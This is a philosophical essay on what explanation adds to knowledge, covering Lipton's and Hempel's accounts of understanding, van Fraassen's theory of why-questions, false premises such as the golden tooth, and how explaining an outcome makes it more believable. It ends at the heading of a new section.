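# Why explanation is not the same as knowing: false premises, false facts and opaque predictors

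## What does someone who knows that the sky is blue still lack?

An explanation is an answer to the question of why something is so. Philosophers of science distinguish explaining from describing the world correctly or predicting what will happen in it, but they disagree about what explaining consists of. The question now matters in practice because people rely on predictive systems whose workings they cannot follow, and they want explanations of the outputs. But it also arises with ordinary facts. In *What Good Is an Explanation?*, Peter Lipton remarks that everybody knows the sky is sometimes blue, but few people understand why.

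Someone who asks why the sky is blue already knows its colour, so a good answer must give her something else. Lipton asks what this is and calls it "understanding". He concedes that the word alone is uninformative, because saying that we value explanations for the understanding they provide is rather like saying that opium sends people to sleep because of its sleep-inducing power.

### Why the sky is blue

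Sunlight is a mixture of all the visible colours, each with its own wavelength, short for violet and blue and long for red. When sunlight enters the atmosphere, molecules of oxygen and nitrogen scatter some of it, which means that they send it off in new directions. An observer who looks at a clear patch of sky away from the Sun sees this scattered light. Physicists call the process Rayleigh scattering, after the nineteenth-century physicist who worked out its law. As Smith (2005), in *Human color vision and the unsaturated blue color of the daytime sky*, sets it out, the scattered energy goes as one over the fourth power of the wavelength λ:

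scattered energy ∝ 1/λ⁴

Air molecules scatter blue light at 450 nanometres (billionths of a metre) about 4.4 times as strongly as red light at 650 nanometres, a ratio given by (650/450)⁴.

Many textbooks stop there, but Smith objects that the same reasoning would equally justify calling the sky violet. The same arithmetic supports his objection, since violet light at 400 nanometres scatters about 1.6 times as strongly as blue light at 450. The violet light also reaches the ground. According to Science News' *Why isn’t the sky violet, Daddy?*, skylight is roughly as intense at violet wavelengths as at blue ones.

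The rest of the answer depends on the eye. The human retina has three types of cone, the cells responsible for colour vision, and they respond most strongly near 570, 543 and 442 nanometres. Two different mixtures of light look the same if they produce the same three responses. For instance, a suitable blend of red light at 640 nanometres and green at 540 looks exactly like pure yellow light at 580. Smith took a measured spectrum of skylight and calculated which mixture of white light and one pure colour would produce the same three responses. The pure colour was at about 476 nanometres, which is blue, so the eye responds to skylight as it would to blue light mixed with white. Royal Observatory Greenwich's *Why is the sky blue?* gives a shorter explanation, that human eyes are more sensitive to blue than to violet and sunlight contains less violet.

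The same page warns against a popular false answer, that the sky is blue because it reflects the sea. Mars has no seas, yet the sky around the setting Sun there is blue. Someone who believes this false answer still knows that the sky is blue as well as Smith does, so that knowledge is not what she lacks.

### Stating what needs explaining

Philosophers have two Latin terms for the parts of an explanation. The explanandum is the statement of the thing that needs explaining, here "the sky is blue". The explanans is the set of statements that do the explaining, also called the premises of the explanation: that sunlight contains all the visible wavelengths, that air molecules scatter it according to the fourth-power law, that the eye responds to the result in such and such a way. (Whether the premises have to be true is a further question.)

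In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, the philosopher Carl Hempel insisted that the explanandum is a statement, although people naturally speak of explaining the tides or an eclipse. He argued that a request to explain the northern lights has no clear meaning until somebody says which facts about them are in question, such as that they normally occur at high northern latitudes, that they come and go, or that they are more frequent and brighter when there are many sunspots. Each of these facts may need its own explanation.

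Lange, Rozanov and von Savigny (2023), in *Revisiting the question “Why is the sky blue?”*, computed the colour of the clear sky with and without ozone, a gas that absorbs orange light, at around 600 nanometres. They plotted both colours on a standard colour chart and compared their distances from white. With the Sun high, ozone accounts for about 3 percent of the blue directly overhead. With the Sun on the horizon, its share rises to 66 percent, because sunlight takes a much longer path through the atmosphere. That share ranges from 39 percent for a very thin ozone layer to 76 percent for a very thick one. So "the sky is blue" covers at least two facts that need different explanations. Scattering by air molecules explains the blue at noon, but ozone accounts for more of the blue overhead at sunset. From here on, "the sky is blue" refers to the clear sky with the Sun well up.

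### Two questions in one word

Someone who asks "why?" may want a reason to believe a claim or an explanation of why it is true. Suppose a person in a windowless room hears that the sky is blue today and asks why. She may want a reason to believe it, in which case "I have just come in from outside" is a good answer, or she may want the physics. Hempel called the first kind of question reason-seeking and the second explanation-seeking. His example of a claim that prompts the first kind is that Plato would have disliked Stravinsky's music. Anyone who asks "why?" in response probably wants evidence and has not yet accepted the claim. Someone who asks an explanation-seeking question normally takes the truth of the explanandum for granted.

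The noun "reason" has the same double use. It can mean a reason to believe a statement or the reason why the statement is true. Lipton illustrates the difference with a competent, honest computer adviser who tells you that your hard disk is badly fragmented. Her word gives you an excellent reason to believe that the disk is fragmented, but no idea why it is.

Even a conclusive proof need not bring understanding, so the problem is not limited to second-hand testimony. Khalifa's *The Role of Explanation in Understanding* has an example from particle physics that can be adapted to the sky. Either the sky is blue or unicorns exist; unicorns do not exist; therefore the sky is blue. The premises are true and the conclusion follows with certainty, but the argument does not explain why the sky is blue.

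### Three tests for an account of understanding

Lipton starts with three fairly uncontroversial features of explaining, rather than a definition of understanding, and uses them to test the definitions others have offered.

A person must know that something is the case to understand why it is, but knowing it is not enough. Galileo makes the same point in a passage that Hempel quotes. Gunners had found that a cannon shoots farthest at an elevation of 45 degrees. Sagredo, a speaker in Galileo's dialogue, has their report, and says that understanding why this happens "far outweighs the mere information obtained by the testimony of others", and outweighs repeated experiment too. More evidence would make Sagredo surer of the fact, but would not bring him closer to understanding why it holds.

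Whatever the answer to a why-question, one can sensibly ask why that answer is true, which starts a regress of whys. Lipton's example is the moon, which always shows the same side to the earth because it spins once on its axis in exactly the time it takes to go once round the earth. A listener who doesn't know why the two periods are equal still understands why she always sees the same side. Lipton concludes that we can use one fact to understand another without understanding why the first is so. Likewise, the fourth-power law helps explain why the sky is blue even to people who don't know why the power is four.

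The remaining feature, which sounds more suspicious, is that in some good explanations the fact being explained is also an essential part of the evidence for the explanation. When a galaxy is moving away from us, the characteristic pattern in its light shifts towards the red. The galaxy's speed explains the red shift, but an astronomer may believe the galaxy has that speed largely because she has observed the shift. Lipton also gives an example in which he finds a torn teddy bear and its stuffing all over the living room and infers that Rex has misbehaved again. Rex's behaviour explains the mess, which is the only direct evidence of that behaviour.

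Hempel called these self-evidencing explanations. By his definition, an explanation is self-evidencing if, when someone gives it, the occurrence of the event it explains is the only evidence, or an indispensable part of the only evidence, for one of its premises. He gave two reasons why such an explanation need not be circular. First, using the argument to prove that the event happened would be circular, but a person who asks why it happened already accepts that it did. Second, the statement that the event happened is not itself a premise, but evidence for one.

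A self-evidencing explanation can also have strong evidence. Dark lines in the spectrum of a star may be the only sign that its atmosphere contains hydrogen or calcium, and the presence of those elements explains the lines. If well-tested theory indicates that such lines appear only when the elements are there, the lines strongly support the explanation. An explanation can also stop being self-evidencing, because the definition refers to a time. Hempel imagines that some people have a disposition to develop skin cancer after strong ultraviolet radiation, and that the only way to find out who has it is to see who falls ill. The illness is then indispensable evidence for the disposition that helps to explain it. If an independent test for the disposition became available, the explanation would stay the same, but the illness would no longer be indispensable evidence for it.

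### Five accounts of what explanations give

Lipton uses these features to examine five broad conceptions of understanding. The answers in the table are his, and the second column paraphrases each conception.

| Conception | To understand why something is so is to ... | Leaves a gap between knowing and understanding? | Lets an unexplained premise explain? | Allows self-evidencing explanations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
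| Reason | have a good reason to believe it | No | No | No |
| Familiarity | relate it to things that are already familiar | Yes | No | No |
| Unification | see how it fits with other phenomena into one whole | Yes | Maybe | Yes |
| Necessity | see that it had to happen | Yes | No | Yes |
| Causation | know something about its causes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The reason conception of explanation does worst, but it has two advantages. It would treat both kinds of why-question alike, as requests for a reason to believe. It also needs no notion of cause or necessity, only that of a reason for belief, which any theory of knowledge needs anyway.

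If understanding why something is so were just having a good reason to believe it, there would usually be no gap between knowing and understanding. Knowing that something is so usually involves having such a reason, so people who knew it would usually also understand why. The owner of the fragmented disk would understand why it was fragmented as soon as the adviser said that it was.

The argument from the regress takes a few more steps. Let E be the explanandum and H the hypothesis that explains it.

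1. On the reason conception, H explains E by providing a reason to believe E.
2. H provides a reason to believe E only if there is also a reason to believe H.
3. On the same conception, a reason to believe H is an explanation of H.
4. So H can explain E only if H has an explanation of its own.

The moon example shows that the conclusion is false, since the equal periods explain why we always see the same face whether or not anyone can explain the equal periods. Lipton claims only that the second step holds in one sense of "reason". A defender could reject that sense and say that H counts as a reason if it would support E, whatever the standing of H itself. That would stop the regress but would not help the owner of the disk.

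Self-evidencing explanations give the shortest argument against the reason conception. On that conception, a galaxy's recession can explain its red shift only by being a reason to believe that the red shift occurs. But the red shift is the astronomer's reason to believe in the recession, so each would have to support the other. This vicious circle would make the astronomer's explanation illegitimate, when in fact it is perfectly respectable.

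Lipton refers to Hempel when he introduces the reason conception, but Hempel's own view was only close to it. Hempel held that an acceptable explanation of an event must show that the event was to be expected, with certainty or at least with reasonable probability, so it also gives a good ground for believing that the event occurred. However, he said explicitly that giving such grounds is not the purpose of an explanation, and he denied that such grounds always explain the event. Certain findings, he wrote, give excellent grounds for believing that the earth's magnetic field varies over the day and over longer periods, without in the least explaining why. He also required every explanation to contain a general law or principle, and neither the adviser's testimony nor the proof about unicorns contains one. Lipton's three arguments therefore refute the view that an explanation is *only* a reason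 for belief, but not Hempel's view. An objection to Hempel's view has to come from a good explanation that gives no ground for expecting the event.

The familiarity conception accounts for the fact that people often ask why when something surprises them. It even fits the moon's constant face, which most people never wonder about, perhaps because they suppose that the moon does not spin. They start to wonder once they hear that it spins at exactly the right rate. But the conception has trouble with the regress, because if only familiar things can explain, and familiar things are things that we understand, then nothing that we do not understand can explain anything. The blue sky seems to raise a more direct objection, which does not depend on any of the tests. Almost everyone is familiar with a blue sky but few people know the fourth-power law, so the explanation leads from the familiar to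 the unfamiliar.

Lipton is more hesitant in his text than in his table in several places. He writes that the reason conception "may" fail the tests. He says it is hard to be sure whether the familiarity conception allows self-evidencing explanations until someone says exactly what making a thing familiar involves, but he puts "No" in the table. He also puts "No" for the necessity conception on the regress, though the text says only that it fails if only a necessary fact can make another fact necessary, or if we must already know that the first fact is necessary.

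The argument depends on that "if", and there is a fairly natural way to resist it. One can say that an event had to happen given certain conditions and laws, and leave open whether the conditions themselves had to hold. For example, the moon had to keep one face towards us given that its periods of rotation and orbit are equal. On that reading, necessity does as well as causation on all three tests. Unification may do as well too, since Lipton suggests that a hypothesis could fit a phenomenon into a wider pattern even if we know of no wider pattern that the hypothesis itself fits into. The tests are good at eliminating the reason conception but less good at identifying the best one.

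### Causes, and some trouble with them

Lipton favours the causal conception of explanation, and it is easy to see why. People can know that something happened without knowing what caused it. They can also know that C caused E without knowing what caused C. And E can itself be essential evidence that C caused it. Very many explanations in science and daily life also plainly cite causes. The explanation of the blue sky does so by describing how molecules scatter the light, which affects the cones, so that the observer sees blue.

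Lipton then lists three challenges. One is that philosophers have no generally accepted account of causation. He draws on the regress to reply that if an unexplained premise can explain, an unexplained notion can also be useful. He also does not think that we understand necessity, unification or the other central notions any better than causation.

A more interesting difficulty is that some explanations do not seem to cite causes. Mathematical and philosophical explanations usually do not, but Lipton also gives a physical example. Someone throws a bunch of sticks into the air with a lot of spin. If we froze the scene as they tumbled, appreciably more of the sticks would be near the horizontal than near the vertical, because there are more ways of being near the horizontal. A stick whose middle is held fixed can point in any compass direction and still be horizontal, but it can be vertical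 in only two ways, with one end up or the other.

We can calculate the size of the effect by treating the possible positions of the stick's end as points on a sphere. If all orientations are equally likely, the chance that the stick lies in a given range of angles is the share of the sphere's surface that the range covers. The share within an angle *a* of the horizontal is sin *a*, and the share within the same angle of the vertical is 1 − cos *a*. The stick therefore has a 50 percent chance of being within 30 degrees of the horizontal and about a 13 percent chance of being within 30 degrees of the vertical.

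Lipton holds that broadly geometrical facts provide the explanation here, and that such facts cannot be causes. A defender of the causal conception could reply that the throw is a cause and is also part of the explanation, since sticks dropped upright and without spin would have stayed upright even though the geometry was the same. This seems right, but the spin explains why no orientation has an advantage, while the difference between 50 percent and 13 percent, which is what needed explaining, comes from the geometry. Lipton accepts that causation cannot account for all explanatory understanding. Since explanations can give more than one kind of understanding, he is content to keep unification, and perhaps necessity, alongside causation.

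The last difficulty is that most of an event's causes do not explain it. Every event has a long and dense causal history that goes back to the Big Bang, but Lipton does not accept the Big Bang as an explanation of why a student has not handed in an essay. To identify the causes that do explain, he notes that many why-questions contain an implicit "rather than". A good answer cites a cause that made the difference between the two alternatives. A rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but not why it rose rather than breaking the glass.

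The explanation of the sky's colour has two parts, which answer different questions. The sky is blue rather than red because air molecules scatter short wavelengths more strongly. This scattering law cannot explain why the sky is blue rather than violet, because it favours violet. That difference comes largely from the human eye. A textbook that gives only the scattering law answers the first question but leaves the impression that it has answered both.

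The same idea helps clarify an old dispute about paresis, a partial paralysis that develops only in people with syphilis, and in few of them. The philosopher Michael Scriven held that a patient's syphilis explains his paresis, even though nobody could have predicted paresis from it. If he is right, a good explanation need not give any reason to expect the event, contrary to Hempel's view. Hempel replied that syphilis by itself does not explain the paresis, any more than buying a ticket explains why a man won the Irish sweepstakes. For Lipton, whether syphilis explains the paresis depends on whom the patient is compared with. Smith's syphilis may explain why he has paresis rather than Jones, who never had syphilis. It does not explain why he has it rather than Doe, who had syphilis too. Scriven and Hempel are thus answering different questions, though Hempel would presumably still want to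 know what set Smith apart from Doe.

The idea of making a difference may also help answer a question that Lipton finds much harder, which is why causes explain their effects but effects do not explain their causes. The red shift is excellent evidence of the recession but does not explain it. Effects can still be informative. To call arsenic poisonous is to say roughly that whoever eats it will die, so we learn what arsenic is like from its effects, perhaps more than we would from its causes. Lipton suggests that causes are special because one could, at least in principle, have prevented the event by acting on them, though he is far from confident of this. Sometimes another cause would have produced the same effect. Where there are many foxes, one fox's movements explain a rabbit's death rather poorly, because another fox would probably have caught it. Even in such cases, Lipton thinks, we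 often give the actual cause some explanatory credit.

### Knowing the words of an explanation

A person can refer to the right cause and still explain nothing, because an explanation depends on how she describes the cause. Suppose decayed insulation caused a fire, and page 17 of the accident report mentions the decay. "The fire broke out because of the event on page 17" refers to the true cause but doesn't help the listener understand why the fire broke out. "The sky is blue because of Rayleigh scattering" is often no better. To a listener who doesn't know what Rayleigh scattering is, the phrase only labels the cause, though it may help her look up the explanation.

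Khalifa considers a related worry, that students can learn a correct explanation by rote without understanding the thing explained. He answers that understanding comes in degrees. These students understand a little, and they understand more as they learn further causal or theoretical details, or more and better explanations.

He was replying to a later essay by Lipton, published posthumously in 2009, which tied understanding less closely to explanation. Lipton identified understanding with the knowledge that an explanation provides and named four kinds: knowledge of causes, of necessity, of possibility and of unification. Reasons for belief and familiarity were no longer on the list. Things other than explanations can also provide such knowledge. A visual model, or practice in handling a thing, may teach a person about its causes even if she can't put what she has learned into words.

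Khalifa grants all this but argues that explanation remains the standard. He claims that whenever someone understands something without an explanation, some correct and reasonably good explanation would give her everything she has grasped and more. He supports this by going through Lipton's examples, which he admits are not conclusive evidence. The claim is plausible for the sky. Someone who has watched a beam of white light turn bluish at the sides in a tank of cloudy water has learned something about why the sky is blue, perhaps more than a student who can only say "Rayleigh scattering". She would still need a fuller explanation to say why the sky is not violet.

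## What if the fact being explained is not a fact?

The sky is not green at noon, but "Why is the sky green at noon?" is as well formed as "Why is the sky blue at noon?", and someone who knows a little physics could begin to answer it. She might say that air scatters short wavelengths more strongly than long ones, and that one of the eye's three types of cone responds most strongly to green light. Both statements are true, but they explain nothing here because there is no green sky to explain.

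### What a question takes for granted

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* gives Belnap and Steel's 1976 definition of a question's presupposition, which is a statement that must be true for the question to have a true answer. "Was there a quorum at the meeting?" presupposes that the meeting took place. If it did not, "yes" and "no" are both wrong, and the helpful reply is that there was no meeting. Belnap and Steel call a reply that denies a presupposition of the question a corrective answer.

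In *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1980) says that a question presupposes whatever all its direct answers imply, where a direct answer gives just enough information to answer the question completely. "Did you wear the black hat yesterday or the white one?" has two direct answers. Both imply that the person wore one of the two hats, so the question presupposes that she did, and "Neither" is a corrective answer. The two definitions agree on such cases, because if every direct answer implies a statement, no direct answer can be true when the statement is false.

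The main presupposition of a why-question, "Why P?", is P itself, because no explanation of why P is true can be correct if P is false. The question about the green sky therefore calls for a correction ("It isn't green, it's blue"), even if the person who asked wants a physical explanation.

### Van Fraassen's theory of why-questions

Van Fraassen holds that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, so that a theory of explanation has to be a theory of why-questions. He also holds that the words "Why P?" do not settle which question somebody is asking. The context has to supply three things:

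- the topic, which is the statement P that the question is about;
- the contrast class, a set of alternatives that includes P;
- the relevance relation, which determines what kind of reason the person wants.

The contrast class states the implicit "rather than" that Lipton also noticed. Van Fraassen illustrates the less familiar relevance relation with the question of why blood circulates through the body. "Because the heart pumps it through the arteries" is a good answer for someone who wants the mechanism, and "to bring oxygen to every part of the body" is a good one for someone who wants the function.

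He also tells a story in which a guest complains about the long shadow a tower casts over a terrace. The host replies that he built the tower in 1930, one foot high for each year Marie Antoinette would have lived by then, and that its height determines the length of the shadow. A housemaid later tells the guest that the host made the tower so high because he had vowed that its shadow would cover the terrace, where he had once declared his love. Her account reverses the host's explanation by using the shadow to explain the height. One can object that only the host's *wish* for a shadow explains the height in her account, and that this wish came before the tower. But the story still illustrates how the questioner's interests can change what counts as relevant.

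With these three things in place, a direct answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of the class, because A". Van Fraassen gives it surprisingly little content. It is true if and only if P is true, the other members of the contrast class are false, and A is true. The word "because" signals that A is relevant and adds nothing else. It follows that a why-question presupposes that

1. its topic is true;
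2. nothing else in its contrast class is true;
3. at least one statement that bears the relevance relation to the topic and the contrast class is true.

Suppose somebody asks why the sky is green at noon rather than blue or red, and wants the physical causes. A direct answer might say that the sky is green at noon, that it is neither blue nor red, and that air molecules scatter short wavelengths more strongly. The claim about scattering is true, but the answer as a whole is false because the sky is not green. Better physics would not help, since every direct answer includes the claim that the sky is green.

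A question can also fail when its topic is true. Sober (1994), in *Explanatory presupposition*, points out that "Why P rather than C?" presupposes that P is true and that C is false. His example is "Why did Willie Sutton rob banks?", which may ask why Sutton robbed banks rather than depositing money in them, why he robbed banks rather than candy stores, or why he, rather than one of his accomplices, robbed them. All three questions have the same topic, that Sutton robbed banks, but each also presupposes that a different alternative is false. If Sutton had robbed candy stores as well, only the second question would need a corrective answer.

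The question "Why is the sky overhead blue at noon rather than at sunset?" has a true topic, that the sky is blue at noon, but its contrast is false because a clear sky overhead is also blue at sunset. This mistake is harder to notice than the one about the green sky, because people usually check the topic, and here the topic is true.

The remaining presupposition fails if somebody asks why the sky is blue and wants to know what purpose the colour serves. The sky is blue and not some other colour, but if nobody designed it to be blue, the colour has no purpose to give as an answer. "It isn't for anything" is then a corrective answer. The question about what causes the colour has the same topic and may have the same contrast class, but it can be answered.

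### When to reject a question

People often have to decide what to do with a question before they know whether its presuppositions are true. Van Fraassen therefore distinguishes between a question that has a true answer and a question that *arises*. A question arises only if the background theory and information that the people in the conversation accept imply that its topic is true and the alternatives are false, and do not imply that any of its presuppositions is false. The responses in the table are an interpretation of his conditions.

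| What the people in the conversation accept | Does the question arise? | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| The topic is true, the alternatives are false, and a relevant reason may exist | Yes | Answer it, or look for an answer |
| The topic is true and the alternatives are false, but no relevant reason exists | No | Say that there is no such reason |
| Nothing that settles whether the topic is true and the alternatives false | No | Find out first |
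| The topic is false, or one of the alternatives is true | No | Give a corrective answer |

People can thus be right to pursue a question even when nobody knows the answer. Once astronomers have established that a star has brightened, they can ask why, long before they have a theory. People should stop asking only if they come to accept that there is no reason of the kind they seek. For instance, if chance alone determines which syphilis patients develop paresis, "Why this patient rather than that one?" has no causal answer, even though the doctor has diagnosed both correctly.

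It also follows that a question can arise for people who are wrong about the facts. If everyone in a conversation accepts that the sky is green at noon, the question why it is green arises for them, though it has no true answer. Van Fraassen makes the related point that a person can ask a question within a theory without believing everything the theory claims. A physicist may ask why hydrogen emits light only at certain frequencies while believing only that atomic theory fits the observations. In either case, people's seriously asking why something is so is weak evidence that it is so.

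### The golden tooth

*Histoire des oracles* (1686), by the French writer Bernard de Fontenelle, contains probably the best-known story about explaining something that had not happened. The medical journal BMJ reprinted the passage in English as *The golden tooth* (2008). It opens with the advice to be sure of the fact before looking for its cause, though Fontenelle admits that most people find this too slow. He then recalls a report from 1593 that a seven-year-old boy in Silesia had lost his teeth and grown a gold one in place of one of them. In his version, several scholars wrote books about the tooth before a goldsmith examined it and found gold leaf over an ordinary tooth.

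The history reflects somewhat better on the scholars. According to the Museum of Hoaxes' *The Boy with the Golden Tooth*, Jakob Horst, a professor of medicine at Helmstedt, went to examine the boy, Christoph Müller, and found the tooth firmly set in his jaw. Tests with a touchstone, a dark stone on which gold leaves a visible streak, confirmed that the gold was real, though Horst noted that Hungarian gold was better. He then wrote 145 pages about the tooth. He thought that an unusual alignment of the planets at the boy's birth, on 22 December 1585, had increased the heat of the sun and turned bone in the jaw to gold. He also took the tooth as a sign of a coming golden age for the Holy Roman Empire, but he expected calamities first because the tooth was on the left side, which people considered sinister.

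Duncan Liddell, a Scottish physician in the same town, correctly argued that somebody must have made the tooth. Chewing and repeated touchstone tests wore the gold down until it was visibly a thin layer, and the boy began to refuse examinations. A drunken nobleman, enraged at being refused, stabbed him in the cheek, and the doctor who came to stitch the wound discovered the fraud.

So Horst checked a different fact from the one he explained. A touchstone shows only that the surface of an object is gold, so it would give the same streak for a tooth that had turned to gold and for one with a skilfully fitted gold cover. Horst had good evidence for the true claim "there is gold on this boy's tooth", but he went on to explain the false claim "this boy's tooth has turned to gold". In van Fraassen's terms, the question why the tooth had turned to gold arose for Horst but not for Liddell, who answered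 the question why there was gold in the boy's mouth.

*Diagnosis, controversy, and technique* describes how the tale became a stock philosophical warning against religious trickery. In *Fallacies of Explanation*, Downes (1996) calls this mistake of explaining a phenomenon that does not exist "subverted support", and lists biased evidence for the phenomenon as a separate case.

Fontenelle's advice is good, though checking the fact and looking for the cause are not always separate steps. A physician who knows of no process that turns bone into gold, but knows what goldsmiths can do, has a reason to doubt the report before he sees the tooth. But the lack of an explanation does not prove a report false. Galileo's gunners were right that a cannon shoots farthest at 45 degrees, although they could not say why.

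The relation between planets and teeth also raises a difficulty for van Fraassen's theory. He puts hardly any limits on what can count as relevant, and says that even witches' spells may count, because he leaves the evaluation of answers for later. If the planets really had been in that alignment, Horst's answer would have failed only because the tooth had not turned to gold. If it had, the theory would have needed another reason to reject the answer, presumably that accepted science does not support such an influence. A critic could reasonably reply that an irrelevant answer should not count as an explanation in the first place.

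### A real pattern under a false description

A false explanandum can be hard to spot when it closely resembles a true one. Van Fraassen borrows an example from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, in which a university admits a smaller share of its female applicants than of its male ones. The gap arises because women apply more often to the departments that reject most people. Each department admits men and women at about the same rate, so the question "Why does the university favour men?" has a false premise.

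Suppose, for example, that one department admits 60 percent of its applicants and another admits 20 percent, regardless of sex. Eighty men and 20 women apply to the first, and 20 men and 80 women apply to the second. The university then admits 52 of the 100 men (48 to the first department and 4 to the second) but only 28 of the 100 women (12 and 16).

The gap is real, and the applicants' choice of department explains it. In this example, departments do not prefer men, so even a detailed explanation of that preference explains nothing. Why women apply where they do and why those departments have so few places are separate questions, and the answers might reveal an injustice of another kind.

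Van Fraassen uses the case to show how one answer can make another irrelevant. Suppose Janet applied in history and was rejected. Women fare worse overall, so "because she is a woman" seems to make her rejection more probable. But once we know that she applied in history, her sex makes no further difference to that probability. Philosophers say that the choice of department *screens off* her sex from the result.

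### Findings that were the other way round

In these cases somebody could have prevented the mistake by looking more closely. But people may not notice that a supposed fact is false, because good explanations of it can be easy to find. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld gave a well-known demonstration of this in *The American Soldier* (1949), his review of a large wartime research project with the same title. He listed some of the project's findings about soldiers in the Second World War and asked why anyone should spend money to establish such obvious things. *Everything Is Obvious Once You Know The Answer*, by Grogan-Kaylor, quotes three of them, from a study of more than 600,000 soldiers: better-educated men showed more psychoneurotic symptoms, men from the country were usually in better spirits than men from the city, and Southerners coped better than Northerners with the heat of the South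 Sea Islands.

Lazarsfeld then revealed that every statement on the list was the direct opposite of what the researchers had found. Less educated soldiers were in fact the more neurotic. Southerners adjusted to the tropics no better than Northerners did. (This last result is strictly the absence of a difference, and the direct opposite would have been that Northerners coped better.)

In *Hindsight Devalues Science*, Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a version of the list with an explanation for each false finding. Some of the explanations are that intellectuals were less prepared than street-smart men for the stresses of battle, that Southerners were used to hot weather, and that soldiers were in mortal danger during the fighting, so they were keener to go home then than afterwards. Each explanation is easy to accept, but the true findings are no harder to explain. Soldiers may be keener to go home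 after a war, for instance, because they no longer see any reason to stay.

Lazarsfeld wrote his list to surprise readers, and he did not measure how many of them believed it. Yudkowsky also describes a 1983 study by Daphna Baratz, who showed college students pairs of supposed findings, one true and one its opposite. One true finding was that people spend a larger portion of their income in prosperous times than in a recession. Students rated whichever version they saw as something they would have predicted. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how likely they would have thought it beforehand.

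Van Fraassen's account of how to evaluate answers helps to identify what goes wrong. He asks how probable the answer is, how strongly it favours the topic over the alternatives, and how it compares with other possible answers. To judge how strongly it favours the topic, people have to set aside their knowledge that the topic is true, because otherwise the topic's probability is already 1 and no answer can raise it. Deciding what information to keep is hard, and he admits that neither he nor the earlier writers he discusses can say much about it.

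An answer can favour the topic without raising its probability. Van Fraassen imagines a thousand alternatives, ten of which, including the topic, have a probability of 0.099 each. An answer lowers the topic's probability to 0.090 but lowers that of the other nine to less than 0.001. The topic is now far more probable than any of its rivals.

Baratz's students were supposed to do this kind of exercise by forgetting what they had just read and asking what they would otherwise have expected. A person who has already heard that Southerners coped better with the heat can easily find a fact that fits, such as their having grown up in it. She is less likely to look for facts that suggest the opposite, and so she mistakes an explanation that fits the finding for one that favours it over the opposite.

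### How explaining an outcome makes it more believable

Hindsight bias does not show that explaining something makes people believe it, because the students had first heard it presented as a finding. Psychologists at Stanford studied the role of explanation more directly. They started from an experiment by Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), who asked people to tell authentic suicide notes from fake ones and gave them false feedback on how well they had done. The experimenters later told half of them that the feedback was false. These participants understood and accepted this, but those who had been told they were good at the task still expected to do better at it than those who had been told they were bad.

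This may be because the participants had explained their results to themselves. Someone whose feedback says she is good at the task may recall that friends confide in her, and she still remembers this after learning that the feedback was uninformative. Ross, Lepper, Strack and Steinmetz (1977) tested the effect of explaining on its own. Participants read a clinical patient's case history and explained why an event, such as suicide, had happened later in the patient's life. The experimenters then told them that the event was hypothetical and that nobody knew what had become of the patient. Participants still rated the event as more likely if they had explained it. So did participants who knew from the start that the event was hypothetical, which shows that the effect did not depend on first believing that the event had happened.

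Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) examined a general theory instead of a single event. Their participants read two case studies suggesting either that people who take risks make better firefighters or that they make worse ones. Both theories are easy to explain, since a bold firefighter may save more people and a cautious one may avoid accidents. Some participants wrote down an explanation. The experimenters then told many of the participants that the case studies were fictitious, but they still leaned towards the theory the cases had suggested. The results indicated that forming an explanation helped the belief persist.

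Participants may have learned something about the patient by trying to explain the outcome, since someone who searches a case history for signs of a coming suicide may notice a real one. But the experimenters chose which outcome each participant explained, and their choice was not evidence about the patient. A participant should have expected to find signs of a different outcome if they had asked her to explain that one instead. Because she looked for signs of only one outcome, she gathered a biased sample of the evidence, even if everything she found was true.

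This suggests that a remedy is to look also for reasons the outcome could have been different. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) asked people judging studies to consider how they would have judged them if the results had come out the other way. This did more to correct their bias than asking them to be fair. Hirt and Markman (1995) found that explaining another plausible outcome also weakened the effect of explaining the original one, even when the second outcome was not the exact opposite of the first.

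### Being able to explain anything

In *Your Strength as a Rationalist*, Yudkowsky draws a general rule from his own mistake. Someone in an online chatroom said that a friend had called an ambulance for sudden chest pains, that the paramedics had told the friend it was nothing and left, and that the pains were now getting worse. This puzzled Yudkowsky, who believed that ambulance crews always had to take such patients to hospital. But he remembered doctors who had calmly and correctly dismissed symptoms that alarmed him, so he concluded that the paramedics must have been sure nothing was wrong. It turned out that the friend had made the story up.

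Yudkowsky thinks he should have paid attention to his confusion, which was a sign that either his beliefs about ambulances or the report was wrong. He draws the rule that "if you are equally good at explaining any outcome, you have zero knowledge."

We can make the rule more exact with probabilities. Let A be an outcome and let S be the fact that someone has produced a convincing story about why A happened. How much S should change our belief in A depends on how much more often such stories turn up when A is true than when it is false:

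odds of A given S = odds of A before S × P(S if A is true) / P(S if A is false)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Suppose A has a probability of 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4. If the person would produce a convincing story 90 percent of the time whether or not A was true, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1, and the odds remain 1 to 4. If she would produce one 90 percent of the time when A was true but only 30 percent of the time when it was false, the ratio is 3, and the odds become 3 to 4, or a probability of about 43 percent. A story that fits A and not-A equally well is no evidence for either, just as the touchstone streak was no evidence of whether Müller's tooth was solid gold or only covered with it.

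Taken literally, though, the rule goes too far. Someone who knows that a coin is fair can explain heads no better than tails. She doesn't know which side will come up next, but she does know something about the coin, and would be astonished by 700 heads in a thousand tosses. A weather forecaster can explain both a wet day and a dry one without being ignorant of the weather, because she explains them by different conditions, which other people can check. If the instruments show dry air under high pressure, she can no longer use her explanation of a wet day. The rule is therefore best understood as applying to a fixed set of premises, which give no reason to expect either rain or sunshine if they explain both equally well.

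Self-evidencing explanations are a harder test. The astronomer explains a galaxy's red shift by its recession, but if the light had shifted towards the blue, she would have said that the galaxy was approaching. She can explain either shift, and she chooses her explanation after seeing the result. The explanations of Lazarsfeld's findings looked so suspicious for the same reason.

The difference is that each of her explanations rules out the other observation. Suppose that a receding galaxy shows a red shift 99 times in 100, and a galaxy that is not receding shows one only once in 100. A red shift then multiplies the odds that the galaxy is receding by 99. This likelihood ratio measures how well the observation supports the explanation, while the ratio in the formula measures how well the existence of a story supports the outcome. The astronomer relies on her instruments for evidence that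 the red shift occurred at all. If she learned that a fault in the spectrograph had produced the shift, she would have to give up her evidence for the recession, as the participants in the firefighter experiment should have given up theirs when they learned that the case studies were fictitious.

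## Must the premises of an explanation be true?

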